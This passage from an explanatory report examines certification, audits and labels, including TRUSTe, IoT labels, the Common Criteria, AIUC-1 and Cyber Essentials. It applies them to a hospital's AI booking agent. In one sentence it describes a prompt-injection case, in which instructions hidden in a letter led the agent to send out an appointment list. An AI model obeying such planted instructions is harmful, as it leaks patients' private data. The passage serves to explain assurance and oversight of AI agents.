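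TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's study. It said 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and every successful applicant had to change something first. Of the four bad members Edelman had named, TRUSTe said one was on its list only because of a database error and two had since left. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. The study discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

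The objection about privacy has some force, because TRUSTe's rules concerned what a site disclosed about its use of personal data and didn't limit how much email it sent. When Edelman gave an email address to one member, Maxmoolah, 485 messages arrived in a week, but Maxmoolah's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses. SiteAdvisor was therefore measuring something the seal didn't cover. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. That is probably right, so a certifier can apply its own criteria correctly and still mislead the public.

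TRUSTe didn't always apply its procedures, either. The Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case, and the FTC (2015) prohibited it from misrepresenting its certification process.

### How a mark can become a bad sign

A certifier doesn't have to be corrupt to produce a result like TRUSTe's. Imagine a market in which 80% of firms are sound, and a certifier that passes 95% of the sound firms that apply and 40% of the unsound ones. The value of its mark depends on who applies. For 1,000 applicants:

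| | Applicants typical of the market | Only half of applicants sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound applicants | 800 | 500 |
| Sound applicants that pass | 760 | 475 |
| Unsound applicants | 200 | 500 |
| Unsound applicants that pass | 80 | 200 |
| **Share of marked firms that are sound** | **90%** | **70%** |

In the second case, the certifier turns away nearly a third of applicants, and the firms it passes are better on average than the firms that applied. But a buyer who chooses a marked firm has a 70% chance of getting a sound one, compared with 80% for a buyer who picks any firm at random. With this certifier, a marked firm is less likely to be sound than a random one if fewer than about 63% of applicants are sound. TRUSTe's rejection rate therefore doesn't refute Edelman's criticism, because a certifier can reject many applicants and still certify a group that is worse than the market as a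 whole.

Unsound firms may well be the most eager to apply for an easy certificate. Edelman shows that a mark is evidence of a firm's soundness only if sound firms are more likely to hold it than unsound ones. In the TRUSTe data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. It is unclear from these figures whether bad sites sought the seal or good sites became careless once they had it, though the first seems more likely.

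A stricter test can solve the problem. If the certifier passed only 10% of unsound applicants instead of 40%, about 90% of marked firms would be sound, even if half the applicants were unsound. Buyers rarely know these pass rates. A certifier could help by publishing how many firms applied, how many failed and how many marked firms later had serious incidents.

Edelman suggests that a certifier can survive for years on the reputation of its first members, because some people are slow to learn that its mark is worthless or never do. If buyers did notice, firms should in theory stop paying for the mark. Companies get better feedback than their customers do. A website can soon learn whether a seal increases sales by showing it to a randomly chosen half of its visitors, but the visitors have no similar way to learn how good the seal is as evidence.

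Security seals had similar faults. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues compared what seal providers promised with what the providers checked. In their summary for the security conference OWASP AppSec Europe (2015), they reported a lack of thoroughness among the providers and warned that seals can make fraudulent sites more convincing. They also noticed that some seals disappeared when a site failed its security scan, so an attacker could find vulnerable sites by watching for seals to disappear. A hospital that sees a mark on a supplier's website should look up the certificate on the certifier's site, because anyone can copy an image.

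### What people infer from labels

Experiments suggest that shoppers respond to security labels on internet-connected devices such as cameras and televisions. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between imaginary devices that differed in price, functions and label. People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for premium functions. Their written comments didn't suggest the labels gave them a false sense of security.

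In *Security Update Labels*, Morgner, Mai and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with more than 1,400 people. Whether a device would get security updates accounted for 8% to 35% of their choice, depending on the product, and mattered most for products they considered risky.

In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023) gave 180 people a financial reason to reveal what they would really pay, because it is easy to overstate this when the money is imaginary. They still paid significantly more for devices with better practices. The largest premium was for cloud storage that didn't identify them. An expert might well have ranked a login that needed more than a password above this, but it earned the smallest premium, mainly because people found it inconvenient.

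Studies of trust labels on AI have had mixed results. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. In the survey, a label increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy more than worries about how well the system performed. *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found no general effect on trust among 453 people. Trust rose only among those who trusted the organisation behind the seal.

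The two results are compatible if much of a label's effect comes from the name on it. A weak test from BSI might then reassure British patients even if an excellent test from an unknown specialist did not. Neither study measured whether the trust was deserved. A better experiment would label good and bad systems and record whether people made fewer mistakes about which to use. The lack of such an experiment is worrying because the 2023 study found the strongest effect where misplaced trust would do the most harm.

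### When people read "audited" as "safe"

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit does and what it does. A company can go bankrupt even if its published accounts are fair. But when ACCA, an accountancy body, surveyed 11,000 people in 11 countries in 2019, more than half thought that auditors could prevent companies from failing by following the existing rules.

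Unreasonable public expectations account for only part of the audit expectation gap. *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (Porter, 1993) divided the gap in New Zealand into three parts. About half came from duties that the public reasonably expected of auditors but that the rules didn't impose. About a third came from unreasonable expectations, and the rest came from auditors failing to do what the rules already required.

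The same division is useful for AI. Suppose the hospital's website describes the booking agent as "independently audited", and a patient takes this to mean that its medical advice is safe. If the patient expects the agent never to make a mistake, the expectation is unreasonable, and a clearer explanation might help. If the patient expects the assessor to have tested the medical replies, the expectation is reasonable, but the criteria covered only identity, bookings and the nurse's review. The remedy is to widen the criteria or stop using the word "audited" alone. If the assessor promised to test the nurse's review and didn't, only better supervision of assessors will help.

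Companies tend to blame the gap on public ignorance, because explaining the checks costs less than doing more of them. Explanations have had limited success in finance. Since 2013, auditors of large British companies have had to describe the main risks they considered and how they dealt with them. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson, in *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?*, found that share prices barely reacted to the longer reports, apparently because investors already knew about most of the risks. Longer reports might be more useful in AI, where outsiders know much less.

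The gap could be wider for frontier developers. A headline saying an auditor "cleared" a model could refer to a few weeks of testing for one danger. Stating the AI Assurance Level would help, though readers new to the term "AAL-2" may mistake it for a safety score.

### Singapore's graded label and America's single mark

Singapore and the United States have both tried to put security assessments on consumer devices as labels that shoppers can use. Singapore's label has been in use since 2020, but the American one is not yet in shops.

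| | Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme | US Cyber Trust Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Form | one to four asterisks | one mark with a QR code |
| Position in December 2026 | 516 products on the public register | no labelled products on sale |
| Compulsory | for home routers | no |
| How long a label lasts | up to three years | three years proposed |

At Singapore's Level 1, a device must meet basic requirements such as a unique default password and software updates. For Level 2, the maker must also have designed it with security in mind and carried out appropriate tests. At Level 3, an approved laboratory analyses the software, according to The Straits Times' *Four levels of rating* (2020). Level 4 requires a penetration test by outsiders, according to Hiverlab's *Singapore, 10 Nations Launch Global IOT Smart Device Cybersecurity Label*. The first two levels rest largely on the maker's own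 work, so the most important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. Shoppers would have to know this already, because the label marks every step the same way, with one more asterisk.

As with the Common Criteria, a higher level doesn't necessarily mean a safer device. But shoppers can look up any product in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, which gives the product's level and the label's start and end dates.

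Grades also let a government raise its requirements gradually. In March 2026 Singapore announced that it would raise the compulsory level for home routers to Level 2 by 2027, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore to mandate higher cybersecurity standards for residential routers by 2027* (2026). Grades make it easier for a government to recognise foreign labels, too. Singapore treats a device with Finland's label as meeting Level 3, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. A similar agreement with Japan took effect on 1 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels* (2026).

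The American design has one clear advantage. Its QR code leads to a public registry of more detailed information, which can be updated after the product leaves the factory, according to *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator. Shoppers can check the mark at a glance, and those who want more detail can follow the code to see how long the maker promises security support.

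The programme's administration has been less successful. The White House announced the programme in July 2023, and the FCC chose UL Solutions to lead the work. Neenan (2026) reports that the FCC paused the programme in June 2025 over UL Solutions' links to China, and that the company stepped down that December. The FCC named a replacement, the ioXt Alliance, in April 2026. In October, the FCC set a goal of getting labels onto products in 2027, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The security requirements, the tests and the registry were still unsettled. The mark also gives companies no protection from lawsuits if a labelled device turns out to be insecure.

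Some details of the Cyber Trust Mark are still under discussion, including how often makers must renew it. A committee of interested parties recommended every five years, but FCC staff prefer every three, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The public can comment until 23 December.

The delay also keeps shoppers from learning to recognise the mark, and CDEI found that certification schemes can fail because users don't recognise them. Both schemes are meant for consumer devices, whereas the hospital agent is software for an institution. An AI label could combine the better features of both, with a few grades and a code that links to a current record.

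### AI marks already on offer

Several organisations offer marks or certificates for AI, and they rest on very different work:

| Mark or certificate | What it rests on | What it leaves open for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 badge | an audit of how the organisation manages AI | whether the agent works |
| BSI's "AI Mark of Trust" | tests of a model's performance, bias and robustness on data the customer supplies | how the agent writes to patients and takes actions |
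| IEEE CertifAIEd | an assessment against ethical criteria on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | how often the agent makes a medical mistake |
| Fairly Trained | a review of the developer's account of where its training data came from | almost everything about safety |

The certificate from Fairly Trained, a non-profit that began certifying in January 2024, has the narrowest subject and is probably the hardest to misunderstand. It concerns whether a developer had permission to use the material that trained its model, and the name "Fairly Trained" roughly conveys this, whereas "AI Mark of Trust" could mean almost anything. AIUC-1, a newer certificate, is aimed at AI agents.

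Nobody appears to have checked these marks the way Edelman checked TRUSTe's. A similar check would need a list of enough certified and uncertified systems to compare, and a test that the certifiers didn't design. The certifiers could start by publishing complete lists of current and former holders.

### What a report on the hospital agent should state

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. They would let the company correct factual errors in the draft but not influence the conclusions. The hospital's assessor could fit the essentials on one page:

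| Item | What the assessor might write |
|---|---|
| Scope | the booking agent as set up at this hospital, in English |
| Version | agent 4.2, with the name and version of the rented model |
| Criteria | no access to records before an identity check; no double bookings; a nurse sees every message that mentions chest pain |
| Access | code for the identity check and calendar, three months of logs, and two staff interviews; no access to the model's internals |
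| Result | all three criteria met after one repair; a nurse saw all 3,000 randomly chosen messages that mentioned chest pain, so a failure rate of up to 0.1% remains possible |
| Exclusions | the quality of medical replies, messages in other languages, and the model developer's security |
| Independence | the supplier paid; the hospital approved the assessor, which sells the supplier nothing else |
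| Expiry | 1 December 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes the model, the identity check or the calendar |

The assessor should also describe the repair. If the agent leaked an appointment list in the first round of tests and passed the second, the hospital needs to know about the leak so that it can watch for the same fault, even though the supplier would rather publish only the final pass.

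The exclusions should be as prominent as the result. Suppliers like to put them in an appendix, where a busy manager won't find them. The certificate is much harder to misuse if the assessor puts the exclusions on the front page and its contract with the supplier forbids quoting the result without them.

Patients need something shorter, which the hospital could show at the start of a chat: "An outside firm has checked that this service confirms who you are before it opens your records. The firm has not checked the medical advice." This notice could link to the one-page report. The supplier would probably prefer a badge that it could use in its marketing.

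## Keeping a certificate true after the system changes

Four days after the assessor finishes testing version 4.2 of the hospital agent, the supplier rewrites two sentences of the agent's instructions to make it sound friendlier. The one-page report is still accurate about version 4.2, but patients are now writing to version 4.3, which the assessor hasn't tested.

The report probably still holds in this case, because its criteria are the identity check, the booking lock and the nurse's review, and ordinary software enforces all three regardless of the agent's instructions. If the assessor had also tested the medical replies, those results would now be in doubt, because a friendlier agent may be less likely to tell someone to call an ambulance.

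### How long each regime's result lasts

| Regime | How long the result lasts | Checks in the meantime | If something changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitemark | as long as the maker keeps its licence | factory visits, usually once or twice a year, and repeat tests of the product | the maker tells BSI, which may test again |
| Cyber Essentials | 12 months | none | the next check is at renewal |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | three years | a surveillance visit at least once a year | the holder reports major changes, and the certifier may make an extra visit |
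| SOC 2 Type 2 | no expiry date, but it covers only a past period | none after the period ends | the next report may cover it |
| Common Criteria | usually five years, for one version | none that follow the product automatically | the maker applies to have the new version covered |

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lasts three years. Each year the certifier checks part of the management system in a surveillance visit, which is shorter than the original audit, and it audits the whole system again before the certificate expires. If the holder doesn't fix a serious fault, the certifier can suspend the certificate, normally for no more than six months, and then withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates also last three years, with yearly follow-up, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

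A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a past period, which the AI vendor Fini says is six to twelve months long. If the hospital gets a report in December for a period that ended in June, nobody independent has checked the six months since. The supplier can cover those months with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed. The letter is a first-party declaration that the accountants don't check, although it usually arrives in the same email as their report.

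CDEI found that, in cyber security, a more detailed certification generally may hold for a shorter time, and a product made of many changing software components is hard to certify at all. One response is to assess the system as a whole instead of concentrating on individual measurements. The certificate then lasts longer but is less specific. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can last three years largely because a supplier's management changes slowly, and for the same reason the hospital can learn little from it about the current version of the agent.

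### The patching conflict in the Common Criteria

A Common Criteria certificate applies to an exact version of a product. The Windows 2000 certificate, for example, covered the system with its third service pack and one named fix. When the maker changes a certified product, it can send the national scheme an analysis of what the change affects. If the scheme agrees the change is minor, it adds a note extending the certificate to the new version. For a major change, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again.

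If the maker of a certified firewall discovers a security hole and releases a patch, a government office that may use only certified products has two bad options. It can keep the certified version, which has a hole that attackers now know about, or install the patch and run a version that no laboratory has examined. The office should nearly always install the patch, because a known hole is usually more dangerous than a possible new fault. But its purchasing rules may favour the certified version, and an official who breaks them has to explain why.

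Cyber Essentials, by contrast, requires organisations to install fixes for critical and high-risk vulnerabilities within 14 days of their release, so a firm that kept its firewall at the certified version could fail. The European Union's version of the Common Criteria, in use since 2025, is meant to ease this conflict by allowing a laboratory to assess the maker's patching process as part of the original evaluation. The maker can then release an urgent fix before the certifier reviews it.

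### Why an AI agent changes faster

The hospital agent has several parts, and different organisations change them. An invented but fairly ordinary timetable might look like this:

| Part | Who changes it | How often | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | the model's developer | every three months | the agent answers vague symptoms differently |
| Instructions | the supplier | every two weeks | the agent reassures patients who need urgent care |
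| Calendar connection | the calendar company | every two months | the agent treats a cancelled clinic as open |
| Reference documents | the hospital | every month | the agent quotes an out-of-date leaflet |
| Patients' habits | the patients | continually | people start sending photographs of rashes |

The first four rows add up to 48 changes a year, or nearly one a week. If every change required a new £40,000 assessment, the supplier would spend £1.92 million a year. If it had only one assessment a year, the assessed version of the agent would be in use for about a week before the next change.

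The supplier can often ask the developer for a fixed version of the model. But developers retire old versions, and a supplier that stays on one may miss a safety improvement in the next. Ordinary software patches create the same conflict, but their effects are easier to predict. A programmer can read the changed lines and work out roughly what they affect, and the Common Criteria's minor-change procedure relies on this. When a developer trains a new model, billions of weights may change at once, and nobody can tell by reading them which replies will differ, so the supplier has to run the tests again.

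Changes in patients' habits are even harder to track because no one announces them. If the agent passed in June and hasn't been changed since, it could still do worse in January because more patients have flu.

### Conditions, expiry, reviews and monitoring

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and the conditions under which it stays valid. Findings would lapse automatically when a key assumption fails.

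Stating the conditions takes little extra work, because the assessor has to decide what the result depends on anyway. It is harder to ensure that somebody notices when a condition no longer holds, because the supplier is best placed to notice but loses its certificate by saying so. Software can help with some conditions. For example, the assessor can record a digital fingerprint of the agent's instructions and code and compare it with the live version each night. But the model runs on the developer's computers, so the supplier may see only a version name and have to trust that the same name means the same model.

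An expiry date is easy for a buyer to understand and costs a fee at each renewal. But the date is set without knowing when the agent will change. Ending the certificate at every change would be more accurate but would penalise suppliers for installing safety fixes. A short provisional period could reduce this problem. The supplier would install an urgent fix at once, the public register would show the certificate as provisional, and the assessor would have perhaps 14 days to repeat the relevant tests.

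Reviews triggered by events let the assessor match the work to the change. A new model might require the full set of tests, a new calendar connection only the booking tests, and a corrected leaflet none. But somebody has to classify each change, and a supplier with a launch next week will be tempted to call it minor. Small changes also add up. If each of the year's 26 edits to the instructions raised the share of bad replies by 0.02 percentage points, no single edit would look worth reviewing, but by the end of the year the share would be about half a point higher, which is about ten more bad replies a day at 2,000 messages a day.

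Continuous monitoring could catch this sort of drift, though more slowly than the name suggests. Say the hospital marks a random 200 of its 2,000 daily messages, normally finds one bad reply, and raises an alarm when it finds five or more. Chance alone will set off a false alarm about once in nine months. The time it takes to detect a real problem depends on the size of the problem:

| Share of bad replies after a change | Average number of days until the alarm |
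|---|---|
| 2%, up from 0.5% | 3 |
| 1%, up from 0.5% | 19 |

In the second case, patients would receive about 190 extra bad replies before anyone noticed. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but produce more false alarms, and staff who have investigated several false alarms tend to respond less urgently. The hospital would also have to pay for marking 73,000 messages a year, probably with a second language model and some human checking, and decide who may read patients' messages. The monitor would measure only the failures its designers had thought of, and it would be nearly useless for detecting a disaster that happens once in a million messages.

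Brundage and colleagues would choose among these methods based on how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth from time to time, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for what changes fast, such as a model's behaviour and settings. This division seems right. The hospital could apply it by having the supplier's procedures audited once a year, the agent retested with every new model, and a sample of messages marked every day.

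### AIUC-1 and its quarterly retests

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents launched in 2025, already includes regular retesting. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), wrote it. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society (which covers misuse such as cyberattacks).

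The certificate addresses the hospital's concerns more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a maker of customer service agents, lists risks including data leaks between customers, invented answers, unauthorised actions, failure to pass a sensitive case to a person, and prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as the letter that made the hospital's agent send out its appointment list.

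AIUC and an outside auditor divide the work. Sigman (2026) describes the steps in *What is AIUC-1?*, written from inside Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited. The company seeking the certificate chooses which of its agents to put forward. AIUC's staff look for gaps in its safeguards and help to close them, then attack the agent and test it for invented answers, leaks and unsafe actions. Finally, the auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

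A certificate lasts 12 months, but it stays valid only if AIUC runs technical tests on the agent at least every three months. The auditor reviews policies and other evidence once a year, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest test results as well as the certificate. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, and Fin recommends checking which version the auditor used.

Quarterly retests are an improvement on a yearly check, but they happen on fixed dates rather than when the agent changes. On the timetable above, the hospital agent would change about 12 times between retests. If a fault appeared at a random time, the next retest would be six or seven weeks away on average, and finding the fault would take longer if that retest missed it.

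The number of tests also matters. According to CFO Dive, the accounting firm KPMG said one of its own agents had gone through more than 900 technical tests without a critical or major vulnerability. Even if all 900 had been independent tests of a single risk, and the agent had passed every one, its failure rate could still have been as high as one in 300. The tests were spread over several risks, so the possible failure rate for each is higher. With 150 tests of prompt injection, for instance, it could be as high as one in 50.

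AIUC's many roles are a bigger concern. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps clients close gaps, tests the result and issues the certificate, and it also works in insurance for AI agents. ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits certifiers from advising their clients on managing AI. Zeltser compares AIUC's position with credit ratings, where payment by the rated companies contributed to inflated grades before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that it has good reason to be strict because it would bear losses on certified agents directly. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear itself, which a buyer relying on the certificate should ask.

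In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the rules for SOC 2 reports, joined AIUC in offering a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The certification is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January.

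The two could work well together, because a SOC 2 Type 2 examination can test whether the supplier followed its change-approval procedure over many months, and AIUC-1 can test how the changed agent behaves. The supplier's yearly record would then cover some of the gaps between retests. Accountants who sign SOC 2 reports must also follow their profession's independence rules. Those rules will help less if the accountants accept AIUC's test results without checking them, so it should be clear at the full launch who is responsible for those results.

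### DigiNotar and the withdrawal of trust

Retests and monitoring achieve little if nobody acts on a bad result. The web's security system faced this problem in 2011. When a browser connects to Gmail, the site presents a digital certificate to prove it is Gmail. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser maker decides which authorities its software trusts.

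DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed regular outside audits, and the Dutch government relied on it for many online services. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke in and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and didn't tell the public. By late August, somebody had used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. This was discovered when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why the Chrome browser was showing a warning. Chrome showed it because Google had programmed the browser to be unusually strict about certificates for Google's own sites.

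DigiNotar's records didn't show all the false certificates, so cancelling them one at a time couldn't solve the problem. Within days, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began updating their browsers to reject DigiNotar's certificates in general. They could do this without DigiNotar's consent or a court order, and the updated browsers blocked the certificates even for users who had never heard of DigiNotar. The company was bankrupt by the end of September.

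Withdrawing DigiNotar's audit certificate would have protected almost nobody, because browsers did not check it. Acting quickly against DigiNotar also risked disrupting the Dutch government, which depended on certificates it had issued. Mozilla at first exempted those issued under the government's own system, and Microsoft delayed its final update in the Netherlands by about a week so that the government could replace its certificates. Browser makers would have found it much harder to cut off an authority that issued certificates for a third of the web.

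### Recalls, and who could act for an AI certificate

Product recalls usually can't be enforced by software. The owner of a dangerous toaster has to hear about the recall, recognise the model number and respond. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that only about 6% of recalled products already in consumers' hands were being repaired, refunded or replaced. Car makers do better because they can trace owners, and some can now send the repair over the internet. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US to strengthen the checks on whether drivers using Autopilot were paying attention, and did so through a software update. Four months later, after further crashes, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the fix was good enough.

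An AI agent should be easier to recall than a toaster. The supplier usually runs it centrally, knows every customer and can restore an earlier version in minutes. It is less clear who should make the decision:

| Who | What they can do at once | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier | mark the certificate as suspended | it would upset a client, and the hospital may not look |
| Supplier | switch off the agent or restore an old version | it would lose income and admit a fault |
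| Model developer | cut off the supplier's access to the model | it has little reason to know about a booking fault |
| Hospital | send all messages to staff | it may not have enough staff |
| Regulator | order the supplier to act, if the law allows | it may be slow, or have no power over booking software |

The certifier is likely to have the evidence, and the hospital controls what happens to its patients' messages, so the best arrangement may be to link the two. The hospital's messaging system could check the certifier's register every hour and send messages to staff instead of the agent if the certificate had been suspended. The designers would have to decide what happens when the register doesn't respond. Browsers have often carried on when they couldn't reach a service that lists cancelled certificates, which lets an attacker defeat the check by blocking access to the service. The hospital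 could let the agent continue for a few hours and then switch to staff.

Staff would also need to be able to handle the agent's messages while it was suspended. At three minutes each, 2,000 messages a day would take 100 hours, or about 13 people's full-time work. A hospital without 13 spare people would be under the same pressure to delay as the Dutch government was. It would help if the certifier could suspend one function at a time, so that after a leak of patient records the agent could no longer open records but could still give out opening hours.

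The certifier needs someone on duty at night with the authority to suspend a certificate on evidence that may turn out to be wrong. Financial auditors occasionally have to take this kind of risk. In April 2013, KPMG withdrew its opinions on several years of accounts at the nutrition company Herbalife because the partner in charge of the audit had passed on inside information, though KPMG had no reason to think the accounts were wrong. A new auditor finished re-auditing them in December and found no material errors. A small AI certifier that suspended forty hospitals' agents over a false alarm could face ruinous claims, so without protection it would probably wait until it was certain. Its contracts should therefore protect it when it acts reasonably and in good faith.

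## Getting buyers, insurers and governments to ask for assurance

The supplier of the hospital agent agreed to an assessment because one hospital manager made it a condition of the sale. If the next 39 hospitals buy the agent without asking for an assessment, the supplier has little reason to pay for another. Attempts to create this kind of demand have a longer history in cyber security. Cyber Essentials is probably the best test case, because it is cheap, the British government promotes it, and most firms are free to ignore it.

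### How far Cyber Essentials has spread

The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), reports that 31,294 organisations obtained or renewed a certificate under the scheme in the year to February 2024. That was about 0.6% of Britain's roughly 5.6 million organisations, nearly ten years after the scheme's launch.

That percentage makes the scheme look worse than it is, because about 95% of those organisations have fewer than ten staff. A self-employed plumber with one laptop counts for as much as a bank. Uptake is much higher among larger businesses:

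| Staff | Private businesses with a certificate |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.2% |
| 10–49 | 3.8% |
| 50–249 | 12.6% |
| 250 or more | 30.8% |

Firms can also install the five controls without buying the certificate. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas, though nobody checked their answers. The scheme has grown from 500 certificates a month in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024.

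Even so, about seven in ten large businesses did not have a cheap certificate that the government recommends. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* quotes Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a defence think tank, who thinks uptake is so low that it is hard to know whether the scheme is value for money.

### Why firms apply

DSIT's evaluators asked certified firms why they had first applied. The main reason was a contract requirement for 35%, a customer's requirement for another 17%, and improving their security for only 16%. The government has required the certificate for some of its own contracts since 2014. Certified firms reported that, on average, a third of the contracts they had signed in the past year required it.

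A purchasing rule can therefore create demand where advice doesn't, but it affects only firms that want to sell to a buyer with such a rule. The government hopes large companies will pass the requirement on to their suppliers. So far 15% of certified organisations have done this, and another third are considering it. Feryal Clark, then the cyber security minister, announced in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that six banks and building societies would explore giving the certificate a larger role in their checks on suppliers. Clark also said only 6% of British businesses assess the cyber risks in their wider supply chain, so most wouldn't notice whether a supplier's supplier had a certificate.

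Some firms that apply for Cyber Essentials to win a contract regard the certificate as a "tick-box" exercise. Even firms with no interest in security may become more secure, because they have to install specific controls to pass. One large business told the evaluators that it had found 500 to 600 machines near the end of their working lives only because of Cyber Essentials.

### What the evaluation could measure

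For the evaluation, the consultancy Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, and interviewed 33 of the holders. The results sound encouraging. 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 85% believed the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks.

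These are opinions, though. The evaluation didn't measure whether certified firms suffered fewer successful attacks because, the evaluators explain, attacks may be infrequent and firms may be reluctant to disclose them. The two groups also differed, and the evaluators didn't have the resources to match similar firms across them. Certifiers emailed the survey to their own clients, and nobody knows how many received it. For the comparison group, interviewers telephoned 8,845 organisations and got 491 responses.

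Certificate holders' own estimates suggest that the scheme changed fairly little. When asked how fully they would have adopted each control if they had never been certified, they gave average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10, though they may have overestimated. Organisations that had never held a certificate were also nearly as likely as certificate holders to agree that they took cyber security seriously (94% compared with 96%).

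The evaluators attribute this second result to overconfidence among uncertified firms, which is plausible. But if confidence is poor evidence of security in uncertified firms, it is poor evidence in certified firms too.

The evidence on the controls themselves is better. DSIT cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, who examined 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet and found that the controls dealt with 99% of them. In their later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully dealt with 69% of vulnerabilities and partly dealt with another 29%. These studies show that the controls can work, but not how many extra firms adopt them because of the scheme.

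### Where the 92% comes from

The government usually defends Cyber Essentials by saying that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. Clark said this meant the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security. Anne W explains in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the data come from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate.

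That insurance pays up to £25,000 and covers only British organisations with a turnover below £20 million that certify the whole organisation and opt in, according to CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover*. According to DSIT, an earlier version of the figure, 80% fewer claims, compared certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate.

If the 92% comes from a similar comparison, the two groups probably differ in how they came to be insured. Firms without a certificate presumably paid for their policy, perhaps because they expected trouble. Certified firms that received theirs free may forget they have it. Either tendency would widen the gap in claims, regardless of how well the controls work.

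A larger problem is that careful firms are more likely to get certified. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of careful firms and 4% of other firms would make a claim each year without the controls, and that the controls halve the risk for everyone:

| | Without the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 1% | 0.5% |
| Other firms | 4% | 2% |

If all the careful firms get certified and no others do, the insurer compares a claim rate of 0.5% with one of 4% and finds 87.5% fewer claims, although the controls only halve the risk. If the controls did nothing, the careful firms' claim rate would be 1%, and the insurer would still find 75% fewer claims. The UK government nevertheless attributes the 92% figure to organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", which could lead readers to credit the controls with the whole difference.

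A randomised trial could separate the two effects. The government could offer free certification to a random half of a group of small firms and compare the two halves' claims. The trial would need about 4,700 firms in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly claim rate from 1% to 0.5%, and more if some firms turned down the offer. That is a large trial, but the scheme already issues more than 3,500 certificates a month.

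### What insurers need before they can reward a certificate

Insurers could create demand for assurance by charging certified firms less, but there is little sign of this in Cyber Essentials, where hardly any certificate holders gave the free insurance as their main reason for applying. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, argues that cyber insurers influence their customers' security, but that market conditions may limit how much. For example, a strict insurer can easily lose customers to one that asks fewer questions.

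Suppose an insurer wants to offer a discount to hospitals that use a certified AI agent. If each hospital has a 1% chance a year of a £1 million claim and certification halves that chance, the insurer saves an average of £5,000 a year per hospital. That saving wouldn't cover a £40,000 assessment for one hospital, but the combined savings would if forty hospitals used the same agent.

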